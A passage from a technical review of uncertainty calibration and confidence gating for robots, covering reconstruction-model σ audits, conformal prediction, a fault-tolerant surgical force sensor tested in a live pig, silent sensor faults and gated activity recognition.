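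As with MonoProb, the ratio of error to σ is highest where σ is lowest. At the median slope of 0.65, a tenfold drop in σ corresponds to only a 4.5-fold drop in error, so tightening the threshold lowers error by a smaller factor than it lowers σ.

*Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026), an earlier study on a single dataset, found an effective confidence threshold for filtering VGGT's output. The audit gives little reason to expect the same threshold to work elsewhere. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) notes that these models also provide no uncertainty for the camera positions they estimate. An error in a camera position can displace many points together.

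### Why σ is too small on new scenes

Deng and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Splitting the datasets into indoor and outdoor, static and moving, or real and synthetic changed the ratio by a factor of at most 1.6. Errors in the reference data could explain at most 12.7% of the failing bins.

Unfinished training wasn't the cause either. Resuming DUSt3R's training on one of its original datasets lowered the ratio from 2.79 to 1.10 after about 300 updates. But a new confidence output trained from scratch was calibrated on the training frames and overconfident on held-out frames. The loss calibrates σ for whatever data the network is training on, and longer training would not change that. Jordahn and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Gaussian loss, where errors on new inputs were larger than the training residuals.

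Even a small change in data can affect calibration. St4RTrack's ratio rose from 0.98 on scenes it had trained on to 6.05 on unseen scenes from the same datasets. MonST3R's ratio rose from 1.38 to 2.34.

Measured calibration also depends on whether errors in absolute scale are counted. MASt3R was trained partly on data with true distances and partly on data where only the shape of the scene counted. On one indoor dataset, its four most confident bins had ratios of 2.5 to 5.9 when the audit included scale errors and 1.1 to 2.1 when it removed them. The larger ratios apply to a robot that has to avoid a shelf, because it needs the actual distance.

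Other ways of producing σ also failed, either by understating the error or by overstating it. Marigold, a depth model, has no confidence output, so the audit used the disagreement among ten of its predictions. The resulting 90% intervals covered only 17 to 41% of pixels. UniDepth v2 predicts its own error directly, and its predicted errors were 3 to 34 times too large.

### A repair with two constants

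A single multiplier can't correct a ratio that varies with confidence, so Deng and colleagues use a power law,

σ′ = e^c · σ^b,

where c and b come from the line they fitted to measure the slope. (The e here is the base of natural logarithms, not the error.) Suppose e^c is 0.4 and b is 0.5. A σ of 0.16 stays at 0.16, while 0.04 becomes 0.08 and 0.01 becomes 0.04. The most confident points get the largest correction, and the order stays the same as long as b is positive. On six of the 168 combinations, the fitted b was zero or negative, so higher confidence did not go with smaller errors at all. The program uses a minimum of 0.05 in such cases, which preserves the order but makes σ′ nearly constant.

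For each model and dataset, the constants were fitted on half of the scenes, using ground truth, and tested on the other half. The last column of the table gives the share of test scenes whose coverage was within five percentage points of its target.

| Correction | Typical factor by which σ is off | Ratio, least confident bin | Ratio, most confident bin | Scenes near target coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
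| None | 2.41 | 1.48 | 3.60 | 0% |
| One multiplier per dataset | 1.14 | 0.59 | 1.47 | 26% |
| Power law | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 33% |
| One multiplier per scene, fitted on that scene | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 87% |

The power law corrects the average over a dataset, but two thirds of scenes still miss the target. Some have too many large errors and others too few, and these differences cancel in the average. The last row shows that knowing each scene's error level would help a great deal, but finding that level requires true distances from the scene.

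A developer without ground truth from the new dataset can use the median constants from the other twelve datasets. This left σ off by a factor of 1.35 in the median case, compared with 1.46 for a single multiplier obtained in the same way. For MASt3R, σ was still off by a factor of 2.22. Refitting on a few scenes from the new dataset brought this factor to between 1.06 and 1.18 for every model, which suggests that a short laser-scanning session in each new building would be worthwhile.

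The confidence value does not indicate when a scene is unusually difficult, but the network's internal features may. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple linear model on those features, and it nearly corrected the slope on held-out scenes in six of nine trials.

### Object detection in snow and fog

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use internal features to correct a detector on roads. The detector draws a 3D box around each vehicle or pedestrian and outputs a confidence in its class, together with a σ for the box's position, size and orientation. Internally, it represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers, called a query. The method, published in May 2026, works as follows:

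1. The developer runs the detector on its training data and keeps the queries of correctly detected objects.
2. For each class, a second network learns how densely these queries fill the space of possible queries.
3. For a new object, this network computes the density around its query. A low density means that few training objects looked similar to the detector.
4. The program compares this density with those in a labelled calibration set and expresses the difference in standard deviations, d.
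5. It rescales the detector's variance with constants fitted on the calibration set, then multiplies the result by 1 + γ tanh(s·d), where s is another fitted constant. A similar correction lowers or raises the class confidence.

Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the multiplier stays between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Beemelmanns and colleagues added this limit to prevent excessive corrections. They set γ to 0.3 for a camera detector and 0.15 for a LiDAR detector, so unfamiliarity can raise σ by at most 14% for the camera and 7% for the LiDAR. If the cart's camera used this method, a σ of 0.06 m could rise to at most 0.068 m and would still pass a threshold of 0.10 m. A developer who wanted the cart to stop for unfamiliar objects could set a separate threshold on the density, similar to one on PROBE-GK's count of similar examples.

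Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the corrections on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and evaluated them on the rest. They then applied simulated sensor problems from the MultiCorrupt collection, such as snow, fog, motion blur and missing laser beams, each at three levels of severity. The confidence score in the table is the average gap between the detector's confidence and the share of detections that were correct. The position score is the average gap between the nominal and actual coverage of the detector's intervals. The table gives both scores in percentage points, first for normal data and then for corrupted data.

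| Correction | Confidence, camera | Position σ, camera | Position σ, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 → 13.0 | 4.4 → 5.1 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| Rescaling, same for all classes | 7.9 → 12.3 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 3.4 → 5.7 |
| Rescaling by class | 5.3 → 10.3 | 1.7 → 3.8 | 1.5 → 5.3 |
| Rescaling by class, with density | 5.8 → 9.7 | 1.5 → 3.5 | 1.5 → 4.0 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary corrections did little better than no calibration on corrupted data. This fits the camera detector's results when all classes shared a correction, where the confidence score was 12.3, compared with 13.0 uncalibrated (lower is better). Corrections fitted separately for each class kept more of their benefit. The best ordinary one, isotonic regression, scored 7.4 on corrupted data, and using density improved this only to 7.2.

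The position scores are easier to judge when converted to errors in σ. If the errors were Gaussian and σ were too small by the same factor everywhere, that factor would be 1.05 for a score of 1.5, 1.14 for 4.0 and 1.18 for 5.3. These factors are small compared with those in the reconstruction audit, but the position score includes only detections that match a real object to within 2 m, so it leaves out the largest errors. It also leaves out objects that the detector missed, which have no σ to threshold.

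Spatial misalignment shows the limits of using unfamiliarity as a warning. Under this disturbance, the LiDAR detector's position score was 8.2 without any correction, 7.6 with rescaling by class and 8.9 with density added. This is plausibly because an ordinary car in slightly the wrong place still looks like an ordinary car, so its query seems familiar. A knock to the cart's camera mount might have the same effect. The published results do not include corrupted timing, which comes up later with activity recognition.

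Beemelmanns and colleagues say they chose γ on undisturbed data, but they also describe the chosen values as the best trade-off between undisturbed and corrupted data. The results on corrupted data may therefore be slightly too favourable, although every value of γ they tried gave a better average position score than rescaling by class alone.

They then trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. The density correction considerably improved the class confidence, whose gap was 10.1 without calibration, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with density. It did little for the position σ, whose score was 10.1 without correction, 8.6 with rescaling and 8.4 with density. By the same conversion as before, σ was still too small by a factor of about 1.3. A driving system that used σ to decide how far to stay from a parked car would have gained almost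 nothing from the density correction.

### Conformal prediction

None of these corrections guarantees how often the truth will fall outside an interval. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades, does so without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the common "split" version, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Applied to the cart's distances, it works as follows:

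1. An engineer takes n readings that the network did not train on and measures the true distances.
2. For each reading, the program divides the absolute error by σ. The result is the reading's score.
3. It sorts the scores and picks the one at position (n + 1) × the desired coverage, rounded up. This score is q.
4. For a new reading μ with uncertainty σ, the interval is μ ± qσ.

Suppose nine calibration readings have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.6, and the engineer wants 80% coverage. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 1.7. For a reading of 2.40 m with σ = 0.06 m, the interval is 2.40 ± 0.10 m.

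The guarantee holds because, if the new reading and the nine known ones come from the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among them. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and in those cases the true distance lies inside the interval. For 90% coverage, q would be the largest of the nine known scores, 2.6. For 95%, q would have to be the tenth known score, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide. The engineer would need at least 19 readings to get a finite interval at that level.

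The 80% coverage is an average over all readings, but a gate passes only some of them. If half of the cart's readings pass the gate, coverage could be 60% among those and 100% among the rest. The reconstruction audit suggests this is a real danger, because errors exceeded σ most where σ was smallest. One solution is to fix the gate's threshold first and then compute q from new calibration readings that pass it.

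However, coverage can't be guaranteed for each individual input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that such a guarantee is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions, at least with intervals narrow enough to be useful.

### Why calibration and test data must be exchangeable

The counting argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration readings and the new reading is equally likely. If the warehouse lights fail and errors double while σ stays the same, every new score doubles too. A new reading then falls inside its interval only if its score would have been at most 0.85 under the old lighting. Only four of the nine calibration scores are that low, so coverage drops from 80% to roughly 44%, but the program would still label the intervals 80%.

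Readings from the same scene can also break the assumption, because their errors are correlated. Deng and colleagues therefore resampled whole scenes instead of pixels to estimate the uncertainty of their results.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit on how much coverage can be lost. The limit depends on how far the distributions of the calibration readings are from that of the new reading. Giving more weight to readings that probably resemble the new one tightens the limit. But the cart can't calculate the limit without knowing how its errors have changed.

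Several other remedies replace exchangeability with a different assumption. Robust conformal prediction widens the intervals enough to cover any shift up to a certain size, but *When Environments Shift* (2026) explains that someone has to specify that size. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) describes a method that weights calibration examples by how common similar inputs are in the new conditions. Developers can estimate this from unlabelled data. The method works if only the mix of inputs has changed, for example because the cart now visits more dark aisles. It fails if the same kind of image now leads to larger errors, for example because the camera was knocked.

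Deng and colleagues tested four published methods that give more weight to similar calibration frames or groups of frames. They judged similarity by the distribution of confidence values in a frame. None of the methods increased the share of scenes near the target coverage, because scenes with similar confidence values had different error levels.

Another approach uses the model's own output to adapt to unlabelled data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates an image classifier with its predicted labels instead of true ones. This reduced the loss of coverage but required larger sets of possible answers, and the guarantee assumes a limit on the shift. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts from camera images whether a robot will stay safe, and adjusts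 the predictor to make its output less uncertain when conditions change. The paper reports far fewer false positives in tests that included small physical racing cars. But without labels, neither method can detect an error that the model makes consistently and with confidence.

### A robot has to cross some ice first

Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, published in May, calibrate separately for different conditions. Their method, OCULAR, corrects the uncertainty of a motion model, which predicts where a robot will be after its next action. A model tuned on dry ground underestimates how far the robot will slide on ice. The robot may be able to see the ice, so OCULAR uses the camera to choose the correction:

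1. The robot records its speed, its action, a camera image and its actual next position and velocity in several environments.
2. The program converts each image into a map of the ground ahead, labelled by surface type, and compresses the map into a few numbers.
3. A decision tree uses these numbers, the speed and the action to sort the recordings into groups with similar prediction errors.
4. The program performs split conformal prediction within each group, using recordings that it did not use to build the tree. This gives each group its own multiplier for the predicted covariance.
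5. In a new environment, the tree assigns the current situation to a group, and the program applies that group's multiplier.

If all the recordings are exchangeable with the new situation, so are those in each group. The guarantee therefore holds on average within every group, not just overall.

Marques and Berenson tested OCULAR in simulation, with slippery areas where the robot's movements were 1.3 times as large as the model predicted. They tested it on each of four maps after calibrating it on the other three. The target coverage was 90%.

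| Calibration | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% |
| One multiplier for everything, from the same map | 100% | 62–72% |
| OCULAR, from other maps | 91% | 91–94% |

The single multiplier was too large for normal ground and too small for slippery ground. On normal ground, it made the prediction regions 40 to 53 times as large as necessary, and the robot failed all 120 navigation trials because every plan seemed to lead to a collision. With OCULAR, the robot slowed down on slippery ground and completed all 120 trials. Grouping by speed and action without the camera information again produced regions far too large for normal ground.

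OCULAR needs no data from the new map, but it needs data from the same kind of surface. Marques and Berenson say that a robot should have crossed some ice before it can determine that icy roads increase its uncertainty. They also assume that ice is equally slippery everywhere. The guarantee covers a single time step, which was a twentieth of a second in these tests. Coverage was below the target with some settings of the decision tree and image compression.

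They also assume perfect perception, and the calibration uses the robot's true next position and velocity. A gate on a perception model has neither. If a dirty lens distorts the cart's distance readings and also makes a wet floor look dry, the program will apply the multiplier for dry floors, and σ will be too small for the actual conditions.

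## A surgical force sensor that stops the robot

A calibrated σ can also become wrong if the sensor breaks during use. In June 2026, a team of engineers described a force sensor for surgical catheters that keeps measuring after some of its channels fail. When σ gets too high, the system switches the robot to a warning state or stops it. The team tested this on a live pig, breaking the connections to the sensor's fibres during the experiment.

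The sensor fits on a catheter, a thin tube that surgeons guide through the body, and measures the force on tissue along three axes. Its four optical fibres contain fibre Bragg gratings, short sections of glass that each reflect a narrow band of light. Stretching or bending a fibre shifts the reflected wavelength. Each fibre carries two channels. A force along one axis affects several channels, so a neural network calculates the three forces from all eight signals.

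Fibres can break in the confined spaces where catheters work, and their signals then disappear. To handle this, the developers trained a single network that also receives a mask, a list that marks each channel as working or failed. Training a separate network for every combination of working channels would require 255 networks for eight channels, each with its own calibration.

### Training with missing channels

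The network learns in two stages:

1. In pretraining, the program hides some channels in recordings without known forces, and the network learns to reconstruct them from the others.
2. In fine-tuning, the network learns to predict known forces from both complete recordings and copies with masked channels. The program varies the masking as training proceeds. A second output learns a σ for each axis from the Gaussian likelihood loss.

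Masking a channel in software doesn't change the force that acted on the sensor, so the developers can use one set of recordings from an intact sensor to calculate exact errors for every pattern of lost channels.

A simplified sensor with two channels shows how this training raises σ when a channel fails. Suppose channel A measures the sum of two forces, Fx + Fy, and channel B measures their difference, Fx − Fy, each with random noise of 0.01 N. The forces vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 N. With both channels, the network can calculate Fx as (A + B)/2, with a typical error of 0.007 N. Without B, it can do little better than estimate Fx as A/2, and the typical error rises to 0.036 N. The network makes these larger errors on training examples with B masked, so the loss is lowest if σ is about 0.036 N whenever the mask marks B as failed.

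A missing value has to be replaced, usually with zero, but an intact channel B also reads zero whenever the two forces are equal. Without the mask, the network could treat a failed channel as a genuine reading.

On test data from the real sensor, the root-mean-square error was 0.0066 N with all eight channels, about the weight of two thirds of a gram. With four channels lost, it was 0.0126 N, compared with 0.0154 N for a bank of 255 separate networks. Removing the masked examples from fine-tuning had the largest effect, raising the error with four channels lost to 0.1318 N, about ten times as high. Removing pretraining raised it to 0.0212 N.

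These are small forces even for surgery. *Learning-based Force Sensing and Impedance Matching for Safe Haptic Feedback* (2026) reports average errors of 0.16 to 0.19 N for the tip of a laparoscopic (keyhole surgery) instrument, but the instruments and loads differ, so comparing the errors is only weak evidence of which method is better.

The average of 0.0126 N hides large differences among the 70 ways that four of the eight channels can fail. The developers approximated the sensor with a linear model and calculated a condition number for each failure pattern, which indicates how strongly the remaining channels can amplify small measurement errors. In seven patterns, the remaining channels could not determine all three forces, just as channel A alone cannot separate Fx from Fy. Five of those seven had errors of about 0.07 N, compared with a median of 0.01 N, and all five involved the loss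 of fibre 3. Among the patterns with a finite condition number, σ rose closely with the logarithm of the condition number (a correlation of 0.943), although the network never received condition numbers in training.

### How well σ tracks the error

The gate uses the largest of the three σ values. This value's correlation with the actual error was 0.74 with the sensor intact and 0.82 with four channels lost. The first result is in some ways more informative because an intact sensor always has the same mask, so σ must have varied with the readings. With four channels lost, some of the correlation comes from differences between patterns of lost channels, which a table of each pattern's typical error would also capture.

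The developers compared σ with the two usual alternatives: the spread across 30 runs of a network with random parts switched off (dropout), and the spread across five separately trained networks (an ensemble). The table gives Spearman's rank correlation and the average error, in newtons, of the accepted readings over all possible acceptance rates.

| Method | Rank correlation, intact | Rank correlation, four lost | Average error, intact | Average error, four lost | Computing cost |
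|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 30 runs | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.0032 | 0.0061 | 30 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.0031 | 0.0047 | 5 |
| Learned σ | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.0028 | 0.0046 | 1 |

The learned σ performs best in every comparison, but its lead over the ensemble is small. Speed is the stronger argument for it, since a surgical robot has to update its force estimate many times a second. The test faults were also masked channels, which the network was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show which method would respond best to an unfamiliar fault. An ensemble might have an advantage there.

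All these scores measure only ranking, but the gate's thresholds are in newtons, so the scale of σ matters too.

### Two thresholds and three states

Below a σ of 0.022 N, the robot is in its nominal state and works normally. Between 0.022 and 0.044 N it is in a degraded state, which serves as a warning. At 0.044 N or above it makes an emergency stop.

The developers report how this works with four channels lost. The lower threshold accepts 69% of readings, and 98.5% of those have an error below 0.02 N. The upper threshold accepts 82%, of which 92.3% are within the limit. That sounds like a modest loss of reliability, but the 92.3% includes all the readings that had already passed the lower threshold. The readings added between the two thresholds do much worse. If both percentages refer to the 0.02 N limit, as the developers' description suggests, the share of these readings within the limit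 is

(0.82 × 0.923 − 0.69 × 0.985)/(0.82 − 0.69) = 0.077/0.13 = 59%.

The published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be from 56% to 62%. Without the gate, about 88% of readings were within the limit. This also gives a rough figure for the readings that trigger a stop. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 readings.

| State | σ | Readings | Error below 0.02 N | Error of 0.02 N or more | Share within limit |
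|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | below 0.022 N | 690 | 680 | 10 | 98.5% |
| Degraded | 0.022 to 0.044 N | 130 | 77 | 53 | 59% |
| Stop | 0.044 N or more | 180 | 123 | 57 | 68% |

Accepting the degraded readings increases the number of bad readings from about 10 to 63. In the degraded state, the robot can't treat the force estimate as accurate to 0.02 N and just proceed more carefully. If it uses the estimate to determine when to stop pressing on tissue, about two readings in five will be off by more than the limit. A defensible degraded mode would stop pushing forward, withdraw slowly or hand control to the surgeon. It could also continue with a larger safety margin, but only if the task allows for larger errors.

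The stop row is odd because readings above the upper threshold had errors within the 0.02 N limit more often than readings in the degraded state. In this range, a larger σ did not mean a greater risk of exceeding the limit, though it may have meant larger errors among the readings that did. The σ values also seem too large for these readings. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.044 N, only 35% would be below 0.02 N, and a larger σ would make that share smaller, but the observed share was 68%. Part of the gap could arise because the gate uses the σ of the most uncertain axis, while errors on the other axes may be smaller.

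The percentages also average over many patterns of lost channels, but a surgeon's broken sensor has only one. So after a fracture, the robot might accept nearly every reading for the rest of the operation or reject nearly every one. Machine-safety standards limit dangerous failures per hour, and converting the 1.5% of bad readings in the nominal state into such a rate requires knowing how the errors cluster in time.

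Another sensor of the same design would need new thresholds. The developers say that each sensor requires its own calibration, and they leave for future work whether thresholds transfer between sensors. In *Confidently Lost* (2026), a study of camera tracking in the dark, a warning-score threshold of 0.65 raised a false alarm on a healthy robot run that scored 0.72. Only the order of the scores carried over, and only within a single camera and one tracker setting.

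### The trial on a live pig

For the animal trial, the developers implanted a hard artificial tumour in a pig's liver, and the robot moved the sensor across it. With all channels working, the measured force peaked over the tumour, as expected. The developers then broke fibres at the connector to disable two, four and finally six channels. This is a more realistic test than masking channels in software because real breaks add optical noise and shift the signals' baseline.

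The gate worked on real hardware, in living tissue and with real fractures. With two channels lost, σ rose slightly and the robot stayed in the nominal state. With four lost, σ crossed the lower threshold and the system entered the degraded state. With six lost, σ crossed the upper threshold and triggered a stop.

However, the published results include no reference force measurements from the pig, so the actual errors are unknown. The developers write that the system stops before catastrophic failure, but the trial shows only that the states changed in the expected order, not that the accepted readings were accurate or that the stop prevented an injury. With four channels lost, the force estimates were already oscillating strongly while the system was still in the degraded state.

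A much simpler rule that counted the missing channels would have matched σ at every stage, choosing the nominal state for up to two, the degraded state for four and a stop for six. σ should do better than counting when two breaks disable the same number of channels but cause very different errors, such as 0.01 and 0.07 N. To test this, the developers could break different pairs of fibres and press the sensor against a calibrated force gauge each time.

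The choice of pairs matters because a break at the connector presumably disables both channels of a fibre. Only six of the 70 patterns with four lost channels consist of two whole fibres. Three of these six include fibre 3, which was lost in all five of the worst patterns. The acceptance rates from masked data may therefore be a poor guide to breaks at the connector.

Stopping may not be safe either. The liver moves as an animal breathes, so a catheter that holds its position can still press on it. The trial did not measure what happened to the tissue after a stop.

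Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, did measure outcomes with another surgical robot. Their robot pulls tissue into a desired shape, using an ensemble of five networks that each propose a movement. It asks a human to take over if the networks' disagreement suggests that the task will fail. The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly, but its change from one step to the next separated successes from failures much better.

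In 40 trials on chicken and beef, the robot needed help in 21. It used the disagreement about position to decide when to ask for help. It asked in 23 trials, 4 of them unnecessarily, and missed 2 in which it needed help. Thompson and colleagues report a success rate of 95%, up from 47.5% without the gate. The 95% counts trials that a human completed as successes. The robot attempted 17 trials without asking for help and failed in 2 of them, giving an acceptance rate of 43% and an accepted error rate of 12%. These two rates measure the gate's performance directly, and the pig trial has no equivalent figures.

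### Faults that the mask doesn't report

The force sensor's σ rises after a fracture because the network receives a mask showing which channels have failed. A fractured fibre is relatively easy to detect, since its reflected signal disappears. With a silent fault, the mask would still show the channel as working.

In the two-channel example, suppose the catheter presses with Fx = 0.10 N and Fy = 0, but channel B is stuck at zero. If the mask marks channel B as lost, σ is 0.036 N and the robot enters the degraded state. If it doesn't, the network estimates both forces at 0.05 N, with a σ of 0.007 N. The actual force along x is then twice the estimate, but the gate stays in the nominal state. The developers tested σ only with channels that the mask marked as lost, so there is no evidence that a fault the mask misses would trigger a warning or a stop.

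*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowing about a fault can help. The researchers tested models that infer one quantity from several sensors, such as heart rate from a wristband, on nine datasets. They simulated ten kinds of fault, one channel at a time, at severities from slight to extreme. They trained one network with randomly chosen channels set to zero, much like the force sensor. The table compares its increase in error over undamaged data with that of the same type of network trained normally.

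| Fault | Normal training | Training with missing channels |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with the channel replaced by its average | 72% | 3% |
| Undetected, average of all ten kinds | 72% | 48% |
| Undetected constant offset | 128% | 75% |
| Undetected noise | 84% | 89% |

Training with missing channels almost eliminated the damage from known faults but left much of the damage from undetected ones. It also made errors on undamaged data about 27% larger. Brandt and colleagues showed that undetected faults can cause large errors, but they did not test predicted uncertainty, so their results don't show whether σ would rise.

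A silent fault can also do more harm than an obvious one. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T, that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In simulation, they either replaced a camera's image with black or froze it at the last frame. A frozen image looks normal but no longer shows where the robot and objects are.

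π0.5 completed 21% of its tasks when the wrist camera was black from the start and none when the image was frozen. The physical consequences differed far more. The robot moved other objects by more than 2 cm in 5% of episodes with a black image and 43% with a frozen one. Contact forces stayed above 100 N for several steps in 36% of episodes with a frozen image and in none with a black one. But black images caused more dropped objects when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed.

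The frozen images also gave little early warning. The robot's movements were almost the same as with a working camera for about the first 20 steps, then went in unrelated directions. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials when a camera overlooking the scene went black and in five of ten when it froze. Suh and colleagues did not use a σ or a gate, but a gate that only checks whether an image has arrived would let the frozen frames through.

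Software settings can determine whether a fault is silent. In one test in the dark, the tracking software failed visibly on the camera's raw images. On the same recording converted to the 8-bit format that cameras normally deliver, it reported a single position for all 360 frames and never tried to find its position again. A robot relying on it would have registered no movement. *Confidently Lost*, which reports the test, recommends checking the tracker's map against the robot's odometry.

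### Detecting silent faults

The software could also work out the mask itself. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) does something similar for simulated driving. Its agent measures the surprise of each sensor's data under a learned world model, then relies on the sensors whose data still fits that model. It outperformed the methods it was compared with when up to five sensors failed, but at least one sensor always remained intact. The simulated failures were also noise unlike anything in training, which is easier to detect than a small drift.

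An uncertainty estimate might also expose an unreported fault if the fault produces an unfamiliar combination of readings. *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* (2019) used dropout to flag possible faults. The variation between runs was high in regions where the network had seen no data. Adding an offset to one channel while leaving the mask unchanged could test whether the ensemble and dropout versions of the force sensor show the same effect.

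Training on such offsets could help too. *From Faults to Features* pretrains a network to recover the original signal from simulated sensor failures, which improved predictions of a vehicle's motion under failures not seen in training. In Brandt and colleagues' tests, a version of this method reduced the extra error from an undetected offset to 37%, about half as much as training with missing channels alone. Its errors on undamaged data were about 20% larger than with normal training.

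The force sensor's pretraining could support such a check because it teaches the network to reconstruct hidden channels. Software could hide each channel in turn, predict it from the other seven and compare the prediction with the actual signal. A large difference would suggest that the channel is faulty, and the software could then mark it as failed in the mask. The developers did not report such a test. The check should work best when only one channel is faulty, since eight channels measure only three forces and some of their information is redundant.

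The gate would work less well for a disturbance that affects all the channels together. Warming shifts the wavelengths that fibre Bragg gratings reflect, as stretching does, so a temperature change could look like a force along the catheter. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Modular and Fault-Tolerant Three-Axial FBG-Based Force Sensing for Transoral Surgical Robots*, built temperature compensation into an earlier fibre sensor for this type of surgery. Without it, the channels could be consistent with each other while the force estimate was wrong, and neither the mask nor the comparison between channels would make the gate stop the robot.

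## When gating on confidence reduces errors

The pig trial had no reference forces, so it could not show how many errors the gate prevented. Gaus and colleagues used recordings with known answers to count the errors prevented by gating models that recognise what a person is doing (*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, May 2026).

These models are classifiers. For each recording, the network assigns a probability to every activity on its list, and the gate uses a score computed from those probabilities. The score indicates only how likely the label is to be wrong, whereas a heteroscedastic σ has a unit and indicates how large an error may be.

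Part of the study still applies to a robot that measures distances. If the warehouse cart can tolerate errors of up to 0.15 m, each reading is either acceptable or not, and a gate has to rank the bad readings above the good ones. The reasoning about thresholds, costs and fallbacks is also the same. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* shows that the best rule for labels uses the probability of error, and the best rule for measurements uses the variance instead. But the accuracy levels below don't transfer to distances, and the study has no bearing on whether a σ in metres has the right scale.

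### How accurate the model has to be

Gating on confidence only works if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true of a poorly trained model. Gaus and colleagues tested when gating starts to work by training the same network on 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70% of the training data, three times each. For each trained network, they computed Spearman's correlation between the uncertainty score and whether the label was wrong. They called a network competent for gating if the correlation was reliably above zero in all three runs and its standard deviation across runs was below 0.05. The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy at which the network met both criteria.

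| Dataset | Recordings | Activities | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy needed for gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | First-person, with gaze | 20 | 46% | about 33% |
| EGO4D | First-person | 7 | 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | Wearable motion sensors and gaze | 8 | 96.5% | about 70% |

The required accuracy more than doubles from the first dataset to the last, so, as Gaus and colleagues note, a developer can't reuse the value from another task. The values are also rough, because they come from only five amounts of training data, and accuracy and the amount of data changed together.

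*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) derives a different accuracy threshold, 50%, from the distribution of prediction margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence if the label is right and minus its confidence if the label is wrong. When the margins follow a bell curve and the model is right more than half the time, the curve is centred above zero and the most confident predictions are mostly right. With the same kind of curve but a model that is right less than half the time, the most confident predictions are mostly wrong, and a stricter gate lowers accuracy. The proof covers a broad class of symmetric distributions. The GTEA models ranked their errors usefully at accuracies well below 50%, so their margins evidently had another shape. With 20 activities to choose from, a model can make most of its mistakes at low confidence.

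The 50% rule matters more for groups within a dataset. When Jones and colleagues gated models that predict hair colour from photographs, average accuracy rose as the gate got stricter, but accuracy fell for the group on which the models were already worst. On a language task, refusing half of all inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. A cart could have the same problem if its network did well in ordinary aisles and badly in front of glass doors, and the rise in average accuracy would hide it.

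*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), a study of recommendation and medical triage systems, states the exact condition under which a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy. The predictions in any band of confidence values must be no more accurate, on average, than all the predictions above that band. A developer can check this on held-out labelled data. The force sensor's two thresholds meet the condition, even though readings that triggered a stop were within the limit more often than those in the degraded state.

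A confidence score that passes the check once can fail it later if conditions drift. Doku found that, on film ratings split by date, a score based on the number of past ratings broke the condition three times, as often as refusing predictions at random did. Scores based on disagreement between models or the age of the data broke it once or twice.

### Seven scores and nearly the same decisions

Gaus and colleagues compared seven ways of turning the network's output into an uncertainty score. Four use a single set of probabilities:

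- Least confidence is one minus the highest probability.
- The variation ratio usually comes to the same thing when there is only one set of probabilities.
- The margin here is the gap between the two highest probabilities.
- Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the activities.

Two more scores come from 30 runs with dropout, and the last from an ensemble of three networks.

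These scores can disagree. For example, a network might give two activities 50% and 45% on one input, and on another give the top activity 48% and four others 13% each. The first input is slightly more certain by least confidence, but the second is far more certain by margin. Such cases must have been rare on EGO4D, because all seven scores' correlations with the errors were between 0.264 and 0.300. When Gaus and colleagues set the thresholds so that each score accepted the same share of inputs, the gates made the same decision as the entropy gate at least 97.8% of the time.

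Two gates can reach high agreement more easily when they accept few inputs. Suppose two gates agree on 97.8% of 1,000 inputs and each accepts 100. They disagree on 22 inputs, so each gate would accept 11 that the other rejects. On EGO4D, though, replacing entropy with the margin changed the accuracy of accepted decisions by less than 0.5%, which suggests that the differences hardly mattered.

A correlation of 0.29 is less weak than it looks, because Spearman's correlation cannot reach 1 when the outcome is only right or wrong. A perfect ranking would score about 0.83 at EGO4D's error rate of 36.5% and about 0.32 at iAssist's 3.5%. The AUROC, which Gaus and colleagues also report, is easier to interpret. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. For entropy on EGO4D it was 0.666, so entropy ranks about two in three such pairs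 correctly, compared with one in two by chance.

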